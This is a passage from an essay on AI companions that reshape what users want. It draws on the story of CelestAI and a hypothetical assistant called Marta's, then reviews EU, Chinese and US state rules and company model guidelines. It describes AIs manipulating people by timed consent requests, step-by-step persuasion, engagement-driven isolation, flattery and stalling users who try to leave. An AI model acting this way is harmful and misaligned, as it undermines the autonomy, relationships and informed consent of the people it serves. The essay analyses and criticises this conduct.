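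Experiments suggest that people may refuse Nozick's machine partly because of status quo bias, a preference for whatever life they already have. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by asking students to imagine they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. When he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% said they would stay. When he told them they were really rich artists in Monaco, about half would still stay. If contact with reality mattered most to people, we would expect nearly all of them to choose Monaco.

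Wanting to stay needn't be a bias, because someone who leaves the machine loses everybody she thought she knew. Dan Weijers, one of the two philosophers who defended friendship with chatbots, tried to remove this difficulty in a 2014 paper. He asked people what would be best for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, and told them to ignore the effects on his family and friends. About 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% who chose it for themselves in a version like Nozick's.

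These results weaken Nozick's argument without refuting it, since nearly half of the people still chose reality for the stranger. They also make it harder to defend CelestAI by pointing out that people in Equestria want to stay there, because people in De Brigard's imaginary machine also wanted to stay, even when they had a good life outside it.

### What Huxley's citizens like

In Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*, the government makes sure people like the lives it needs them to lead. It grows them in bottles, plays slogans to them while they sleep, and gives them a drug called soma when they feel low. Mustapha Mond, one of the ten men who run the world, explains that people are happy because "they never want what they can't get".

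The numbered defence doesn't excuse Mond, because nobody consents to this conditioning. CelestAI at least has to ask for consent. But lack of consent can't be the whole objection, since children don't consent to their upbringing either.

Huxley gives a better reason for objecting, which is that Mond's government chooses workers' tastes for the sake of the economy. It once encouraged one working caste to love flowers so that they would pay to travel to the countryside, but a love of nature did not create work for factories. Nurses now teach the caste's babies to hate flowers by giving them electric shocks when they touch them. The workers are taught to hate the countryside but love country sports, which require both transport and equipment. The government would have chosen different tastes if those had sold more equipment, whereas a parent who gets her daughter to like hill walking usually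 does so because she thinks it will be good for her.

Marta's assistant is similar if it talked her out of the choir because that made her send more messages. CelestAI is a harder case because it has no factories to keep busy and does aim to satisfy Lars's values, though only through friendship and ponies. Even if Lars would have been happiest running a bar in Hamburg, CelestAI would have had to make him want to be a pony.

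### True statements and a word ladder

CelestAI says it can tell the studio's employees only what it believes is true. Under this rule, it can still change the facts by changing people's circumstances, or mislead people by choosing which facts to mention. If an assistant knows fifty good things and fifty bad things about Marta's choir and tells her only ten of the bad ones, she will probably misjudge the choir.

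Nor does a rule against falsehood stop an AI from changing what people want while their beliefs stay accurate, as Marta's assistant did.

Two readers of the story argued online about whether it would be right for CelestAI to change Lars further. One thinks Lars could have a far better life than one of drinking and sex, and that an AI with enough power should help him towards it. The other thinks a person may prefer to live as Lars does and want to keep that preference, and that nobody has a duty to be improvable.

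The defender would let anyone try to change a person's mind with reasons, even to talk him into murder. They could tell him facts he doesn't know, point out that his preferences conflict, or give him a moral argument he hasn't heard. But the defender would not let them hum a tune that happens to overwrite a preference in his brain, because the tune exploits a side effect of how his mind is built, and the person he becomes doesn't follow from the person he was. A pill that turned Gandhi into a murderer would be wrong for the same reason, since it gives him neither a fact nor an argument.

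The critic replies that a capable persuader wouldn't need the tune, because it could change someone's preferences in small steps that each seem acceptable. In a word ladder, "cold" becomes "cord", "card", "ward" and finally "warm", one letter at a time, and every step is a proper word. Similarly, nobody's preferences are completely consistent, and the persuader can use each inconsistency to move a person one step further. The critic adds that people couldn't forbid a much more intelligent system to "hack" them, because they couldn't define hacking precisely enough. If both methods lead to the same result, the critic sees no reason to prefer one.

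The defender admits that the line between reasons and side effects is a moral one, based on people's own preferences about how others may change them. An AI can't make crossing it acceptable by changing those preferences first. Doctors sometimes cross the line when they treat people with severe mental illness, and the defender accepts this because the world is better for it. But CelestAI has complete control of a world in which Lars can't inconvenience anyone, so it doesn't have that excuse.

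The word ladder is a good objection to judging an influence one step at a time, but it doesn't show that all methods are equally good. If someone of similar ability gives Lars bad reasons for uploading, he has some chance of noticing, and the argument can fail. But if CelestAI could lead him to either conclusion by steps he accepts, his reaching one of them is no evidence that it is right. Rules about method therefore protect people fairly well from a clumsy persuader, but with one like CelestAI, people would also need limits on what it tries to achieve.

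### Consent when the asker can predict the answer

Lars's consent to uploading was invalid. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argue in their 1986 history of informed consent that people give it only if they authorise something intentionally, with substantial understanding and without being controlled by someone else. Lars was drunk when he agreed, and he didn't know how much he would dislike being a pony.

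In a better case, Lars is sober, CelestAI has answered all his questions truthfully, and he takes a week to decide. But CelestAI chose that week, just after his savings became worthless and his last close friend uploaded, because its model of him predicted that he would agree.

Consent can be valid even if someone predicted it. Marta's sister knows that Marta will say yes to dinner on her birthday, and Marta's yes is still valid. But her sister didn't arrange for Marta to be lonely that day so that she would accept. Her sister can normally infer from a yes that Marta would like to come. CelestAI learns nothing from Lars's yes about whether Equestria is good for him, because he agrees at the one moment when he was bound to.

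Someone seeking a person's consent also puts pressure on him by making his alternatives worse, even without a threat. Whenever CelestAI persuades someone to upload, fewer people are left to bake bread or drive ambulances, so life on Earth gets worse for everyone still deciding. A dying patient who agrees to surgery also has only bad alternatives, but the surgeon didn't cause her disease. CelestAI didn't cause a terminally ill person's disease either, so her agreement to upload could be valid if CelestAI told her everything.

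A no also has to count. Suppose each of CelestAI's approaches has a 2% chance of persuading Lars, independently of the others. (The figure is invented.) After n approaches, the chance that he has agreed is

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 87% after a hundred. Refusing only means that CelestAI will ask again, while agreeing destroys his body and can't be undone. The last man on Earth got his refusal to stick only by dying.

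Ordinary practice suggests some protections. If someone refuses a change, the AI could be barred for a year from raising the subject or changing the person's circumstances in order to raise it again. A change could end after a one-month trial unless the person asks to continue it, though the trial might change what they want. The AI could be required to reveal what it predicted and why it asked when it did. Someone with nothing to gain could review the request before the AI makes it, as ethics committees review medical experiments before researchers approach patients. Those committees exist partly because a patient's agreement isn't enough to make an experiment acceptable.

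None of these would stop an AI that could get any answer it wanted from anyone, including the reviewer. They would work better against existing chatbots, which predict people far less well and often fail to persuade them.

The problem with Marta's consent is simpler. She agreed to a film one evening and a long bath another, but nobody asked her whether she wanted to stop wanting friends. Accepting each suggestion didn't mean she agreed to their combined effect, particularly if she couldn't foresee it and the assistant's training had favoured those suggestions because they had that effect. The company would have a much better defence if it had asked her about this in the first week and she had said yes.

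### People who didn't agree

CelestAI harms many who never consented. It destroys aliens, and the people who stay behind watch civilisation collapse around them. The claim that nobody else suffers is more plausible for one woman and her chatbot, but small effects can add up. A choir can manage without one singer who stays at home with a chatbot, but if fifteen do so, it may close, and the singers who still want to come lose it too.

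The colleague who lives near Marta might also have been glad to get a message from her. She doesn't owe him friendship, so she doesn't wrong him by not writing. But he has still lost something, and a satisfaction survey of the company's users won't record it.

### Friends made to order

CelestAI gives each person in Equestria a world and pony companions designed for that person's benefit. David becomes close to Butterscotch after defending her from other ponies who bully her. Once he uploads, CelestAI makes her real by giving her a neural network of her own, but it also changes parts of her past, including the constant bullying.

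People dispute whether chatbots can care about anyone, but Butterscotch can if she has a mind. She is always there, and she and David care about each other, which is most of what Baumeister and Leary thought belonging required. But she cares about him because CelestAI made her for him, and people usually value a friend's affection partly because the friend could have given it to someone else.

One could answer that people don't choose all their attachments either. A baby doesn't choose her parents, and people don't think less of her love for that. People have bred dogs for thousands of years to like human company, and a dog's affection still seems genuine. So Butterscotch's affection may be real even though CelestAI designed it.

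But children grow up, and they can then decide they don't like their parents much. Parents who raised a daughter so that she could never want to leave home would wrong her, even if she was happy there. If CelestAI built Butterscotch so that she could never tire of David, it may have wronged her in the same way. She would then be another person who never consented, and the defence overlooks her because she didn't exist when David agreed.

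Suppose instead that Butterscotch can quarrel with David, make friends he dislikes and leave him. How she came to exist would then matter much less, and he would have good reason to feel that he belongs with her. CelestAI could give her this freedom if David values friends who are free to go, but it would do so only because that satisfies him. If he came to prefer friends who never leave, CelestAI would have no reason of its own to keep Butterscotch free.

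## What laws and company rules forbid

The main laws on AI manipulation forbid certain methods, harms and, for children, features. None of them forbids a company to change what people want. The assistant that talked Marta out of wanting friends may therefore be legal or illegal, depending on where she lives and what a regulator could prove.

| Rule | Influence it forbids | Whom it protects | What somebody must prove |
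|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Everyone | Distorted behaviour, and significant harm that has happened or is likely |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting a vulnerability | People vulnerable through age, disability or a social or economic situation | The same |
| China's measures on human-like AI | Inducing dependence, emotional manipulation, obstructing a user who wants to leave | Users of companion services, with extra rules for minors and the elderly | Damage for some bans, only the conduct for others |
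| California's SB 243 | Mainly passing for human, and sexual material for minors | Mostly minors and people at risk of suicide | A breach, plus an injury if a user sues |
| New York's S9051B | Twelve features, including simulated emotion and flattery | People under 18 | That the chatbot had the feature |

### Europe's ban on harmful manipulation

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, in force since February 2025, applies only when four conditions are all met. First, someone must market, launch or use an AI system. Second, the system must use techniques that are subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive. Third, the techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to one they would not otherwise have made. Fourth, that decision must cause significant harm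 or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can cover a system even if its makers didn't intend it to manipulate anyone. The system may have picked up such techniques from its training data, or learned that they earn better ratings from people. The Commission excuses "merely incidental" manipulation, but only if the provider has taken suitable precautions against likely serious harm. A company that had ignored its own testers' warnings would find this excuse hard to use.

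The European Commission also includes techniques that people notice but can't resist, so a companion that openly pleads with its user could qualify. True statements can qualify too, because the Commission borrows from EU consumer law, under which a company can mislead people by the way it presents accurate information.

Harm is the hardest condition to prove. The European Commission describes two AI companions. As an example of psychological harm, it gives a companion that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make people dependent on it, and encourages addiction-like behaviour that may end in suicide attempts or violence. The other is also human-like, responds to users' emotions and holds their attention better as a result, but the ban doesn't cover it because it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The two products could look identical at release, and their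 makers might not know for months whether their product causes serious harm.

Trials of AI companions have mostly found small average effects, which will make harm difficult to show. Authorities will normally assess how a system affects an average member of the group it targets, but the European Commission lets them look at particular people when the manipulation is personalised. That would matter for a chatbot that manipulated only two users in a hundred.

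The bans probably would not cover Marta's assistant. A regulator could argue that it impaired her ability to decide, because she had no idea how it might affect her behaviour, and the Commission thinks an informed decision requires that understanding. Harm would be harder to show, since she is healthy, content and no poorer. A regulator could call the loss of her wish for friends a psychological harm, as the Commission accepts that such harm can build up slowly and go unnoticed. But the Commission also says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

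Critics can fairly object that a harm threshold misses slow changes in what people want, especially when people like the result. The best reply is that some threshold is necessary, because a law against every hidden influence on people's wants would cover much advertising and some therapy. The European Commission gives the example of a therapy chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban doesn't apply to it, because the benefit to people's health outweighs the discomfort it causes. People who think manipulation can wrong someone even when it does them good will find that too lenient.

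Other European laws do not require proof of significant harm. Consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive commercial practices that could change an average consumer's buying decision. It might cover an AI companion that begs a user to renew her subscription, but it would help Marta less, because her assistant pushed her to spend her evenings with it more than to spend money. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using interfaces that trick users ("dark patterns") and requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their recommender systems create.

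Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable, and the regulator need not show that the system impaired an informed decision. Extreme poverty counts as such a situation, but the European Commission says loneliness doesn't, because anyone can be lonely. Lonely people, who are the most likely to want an AI companion, therefore get no special protection for their loneliness, though a company that exploits it could still break the general ban.

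### China's rules on dependence

China regulates emotional dependence more directly. Five government bodies jointly issued interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and education are exempt if they don't involve such interaction.

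Part of the motive came from the American case against Character.AI, which people in Chinese policy circles often cite (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Carnegie also reports that a standards body listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk in September 2025.

*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, translates the measures in full. Article 8 forbids companies to pander to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage users' real relationships. It also forbids emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their lawful interests. The three parts of the first ban read most naturally as a single chain of events, so a regulator may have to show that relationships suffered. If so, it shares some of the weakness of the European ban, because friendships take longer to lapse than most studies last.

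Under Article 10, companies may not make it a goal of the service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A regulator could apply this rule to the score a company uses in training, before anyone is harmed. But a company that rewards its chatbot for the number of messages could argue that its goal was engagement and that dependence was a by-product. Europe's ban deals with this defence better because it covers a system's effects even if the company did not intend them.

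Article 19 is the most practical rule, because enforcing it requires no proof of harm and an inspector can test an app in five minutes by saying goodbye to it. When a user asks to leave, whether by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not delay her by continuing the conversation. This would rule out most of the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in replies to goodbyes.

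The measures also address some complaints people have made when companies change or close a companion. Providers must let users copy their conversations and must announce a closure in advance where they can. They may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14.

China's fines are very small by European standards. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives the usual maximum as 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000, and double that if someone's life or health is harmed. Authorities can also order a company to stop offering the service, which is a more serious threat. App stores must check that companions have passed any required safety assessment, and can remove those that break the rules.

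The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026) also criticise the measures in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, finding the definitions loose and the duties of different companies unclear. They object to the use of a single criterion for vulnerability and propose adding people's mental condition. That would help with the problem Europe's list leaves open, since a depressed forty-year-old may need more protection than a cheerful seventy-year-old.

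### Losing a companion to regulation

The first visible effect of the Chinese rules was that companies withdrew AI companions. *'He Really Is Like My Family, Like My Lover'*, from IBTimes UK, reports that ByteDance removed user-made companions from its chatbot Doubao, where people had created more than eight million characters. Users had until mid-October to export their conversations. Alibaba and Tencent withdrew similar features, and NetEase said it would close its companion app. Li Linlin cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend, according to *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

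Opponents say such bans take a comfort away from people who have few others. The objection is serious, because AI companions do seem to relieve loneliness for a while, and an adult who knows she is talking to an AI may reasonably decide that the relief is worth having.

The rules don't forbid companions for adults, and *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that basic conversation, including emotional support, remains available. The companies chose to withdraw features instead of redesigning them. But a government that imposes vague duties should expect cautious companies to do this, so it shares the responsibility. A longer transition, with a way to move a character to another service, would have spared people some grief without giving up the aim of the rules.

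The same Global Times report describes a 16-year-old boy who used to talk to Doubao when he had a problem and didn't know whom to tell. He stopped when the feature was removed. Whether this was good for him depends mostly on whether he now tells somebody else, and no rule about chatbots can make that happen. Other minors have found ways around the restrictions. The consequences reported so far come from companies acting early, not from fines.

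### Disclosure laws in American states

American states began with more modest demands. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that twelve states had passed by September 2026. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for noticing suicidal thoughts and referring people to help. Only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

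New York's first AI companion law, from 2025, requires AI companions to remind users every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. WSHU (2025), a public radio station, reports that the state's attorney general enforces the law and that the penalties fund suicide prevention.

California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires companies to say that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is an AI and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images for minors or urging them to do something sexual. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Legislators removed a requirement in an earlier draft that companies prevent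 rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique slot machines use, and the remaining rules have little to do with changing what people want.

Several later laws address manipulation more directly. Tobey and colleagues find that ten of the twelve laws give minors extra protection. These typically require companies to take reasonable measures to prevent rewards for using the chatbot more and to prevent emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from asking adults for help. Connecticut goes further and forbids companies from offering minors a companion that they could foresee was capable of certain harmful interactions, even if no child has yet had one.

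For adults, these laws require little beyond disclosure and help in a crisis. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, sees a difference in philosophy, with American law leaving people to choose their own relationships with AI and intervening to prevent extremes such as suicide, while China treats those relationships as a matter for society and tries to protect real social ties. This contrast fits the laws Xin compared, which were a draft of the Chinese measures and the first New York and California laws, but it fits New York's newest law badly.

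Most of these laws are so new that authorities have had to use older ones against AI companions, and two have done so without having to define emotional dependence. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million in 2025 for breaking privacy law, including through poor age checks. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, relying partly on consumer protection law.

### New York's list for minors

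The New York Assembly passed S9051B unanimously, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not provide to people under 18. A chatbot may not, for example:

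- suggest that it is human, is alive or has human emotions;
- imply that it has a personal relationship with the user;
- present something as its own opinion or make emotional appeals;
- flatter the user;
- ask about her feelings when her message didn't call for it;
- encourage her to keep secrets or cut herself off from others;
- use personal information that she gave it more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session.

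The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation without proving that anyone intended these outputs or that they harmed a child. An AI companion telling a 15-year-old girl "I exist solely for you" would be a clear violation.

The law also covers much more than companions. The New York State Senate text includes any generative AI that gives continuing, adaptive replies in ordinary language, except for customer service, internal business tools and some narrow research or technical aids. Companies must treat every user in the state as a minor until they have checked her age by an approved method, and they can't just take her word that she is an adult. Marta, who is 52, may therefore find her assistant unusually cold in January until she proves her age.

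In *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), the consultant Markus Brinsa collects the main objections. One, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, is that the rule on old information may forbid a chatbot to warn a child who asks about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it the day after mentioning her peanut allergy. This objection is convincing, and legislators could meet it with an exception for safety. The same group asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" is encouragement or illegal flattery. A sensible judge would probably call it encouragement, but few companies will risk $25,000 per violation to test that.

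A chatbot's replies also vary, and New York's law applies to features that produce a forbidden output "at any point", so a single odd sentence in a million conversations might be a violation. Brinsa contrasts this with California's new SB 1119, which calls for reasonable measures, risk assessments and independent audits. California's approach is fairer to a careful company that has bad luck, but New York's is better for dealing with a company that has excellent paperwork but whose chatbot still tells children it will miss them.

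### What Anthropic and OpenAI require of their models

For adults, the strictest rules about flattery and dependence are those that companies have written for themselves. Anthropic trains its model Claude on a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version says that Claude should not flatter people or try to maximise how much they engage with it or rely on it. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who wants a piece of code doesn't usually want a lesson in writing it. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give that support and also help her find other sources of it.

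The constitution also forbids Claude to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. Under the constitution, it is a warning sign if Claude would not be comfortable telling people how it is influencing them.

Under OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, models should not be sycophantic or steer users towards the models' own agendas. In autumn 2025, OpenAI added that models should respect users' ties to other people and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

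An assistant that praised Marta's independence every Tuesday would break both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, though probably for different reasons. OpenAI's rule concerns what is happening to her other relationships, while Anthropic's concerns what she would endorse on reflection. By the end of the year, she might endorse everything the assistant does. OpenAI's rule is cruder, but an assistant can't satisfy it just by changing her mind.

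Written rules only help if models follow them. The Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. That October, OpenAI published the results of a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in which users seemed emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. According to the company's automated grading, an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the previous version.

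That is a large improvement in test results, but OpenAI chose the conversations, wrote the standard and did the grading. It also judged single conversations, so the test can't show whether people came to rely on ChatGPT less. Cheng's comparison of 11 models is closer to an independent check on flattery, though it covers older models and was not designed to test either document.

Users can't enforce these documents, and the companies can rewrite them at any time. They still matter a little in law, because American regulators can treat a broken public promise as consumer deception.

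### Whether reminders help

Nearly all these laws rely on telling people that the chatbot isn't human. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues, who study people's relationships with chatbots, argue that this may not help and may even do harm. Most users already know they are talking to a chatbot, and some confide in it because it isn't a person who could judge them. Telling users who have nobody else that their companion isn't human may mainly remind them that they are alone.

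The worry is plausible, and China's rules may make it worse. In City-Yuwa's translation, they require two kinds of reminder. Every user gets a reminder about the time after every two hours of continuous use. A user who shows signs of excessive dependence also gets a pop-up saying that an AI wrote what she is reading. The pop-up therefore goes to the people likely to be most upset by it.

Users' beliefs are not always as firm as critics of reminders suppose. In Kirk's trial, people who used a warm chatbot for a month became slightly more inclined to think AI is conscious. Liu Xiaochun, an academic quoted in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), wants reminders when users begin to confuse virtual ties with real ones. Young children may also need more than one reminder. In a survey of over 8,500 Chinese minors that Xinhua cites, more than 20% said they only wanted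 to chat with AI and not with real people, though a child can have that preference without being confused about what AI is.

A reminder about time seems less risky. Lin Jing, a 20-year-old student who told the Global Times that she had grown attached to her companion, says the pop-ups help her keep track of how long she has been chatting, though this is only one user's account in a state newspaper. A company could randomly vary the wording and timing of reminders and see how users felt and what they did next. Such a trial would be cheap, and legislators in New York and California would have been wise to wait for one before choosing a three-hour interval.

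### Free speech

In the United States, companies may also challenge these laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, already says that the vague wording of New York's law raises First Amendment problems, according to Brinsa. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, partly because the state couldn't show that the games harmed them. New York could likewise have to show that AI companions cause harm, and the evidence so far is mixed.

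The state could answer that it is regulating a product, not a speaker with opinions to protect. A federal judge in Florida was sympathetic to this argument in May 2025, when she refused to hold at an early stage of a lawsuit that Character.AI's output was speech. But users also have a right to receive information, and a ban on "personal opinions" is a ban on content by any ordinary understanding. Rules about conduct should be easier to defend. For example, a law could require a chatbot to stop talking when the user says goodbye without restricting what it says before then.

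### Treating addictive design as a defect

The legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero proposes treating the addictive design of an AI companion as a product defect, so that people it injured could claim compensation as they would for a car with bad brakes. Courts could look at the whole design, including what the company rewarded in training, and legislators would not need to list in advance what a companion may not say.

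In many American states, a product has a defective design if its maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative. The test of six companion apps gives claimants some evidence of such an alternative, because one of the apps, Flourish, let users leave without protest. A company could answer that Flourish is a wellbeing app and that customers of the company's own app want more drama.

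In Florida, a mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The judge let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Matthew and Maria Raine have sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide.

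Claimants still have to show that the design caused their injury, which is difficult if they were unhappy before they downloaded the app. The injury must also be one that courts recognise. The EU's new directive on defective products covers software and medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a user whose dependence led to severe depression might have a claim. Marta has no diagnosis and no complaint, and she would have to seek compensation for losing something she no longer wants.
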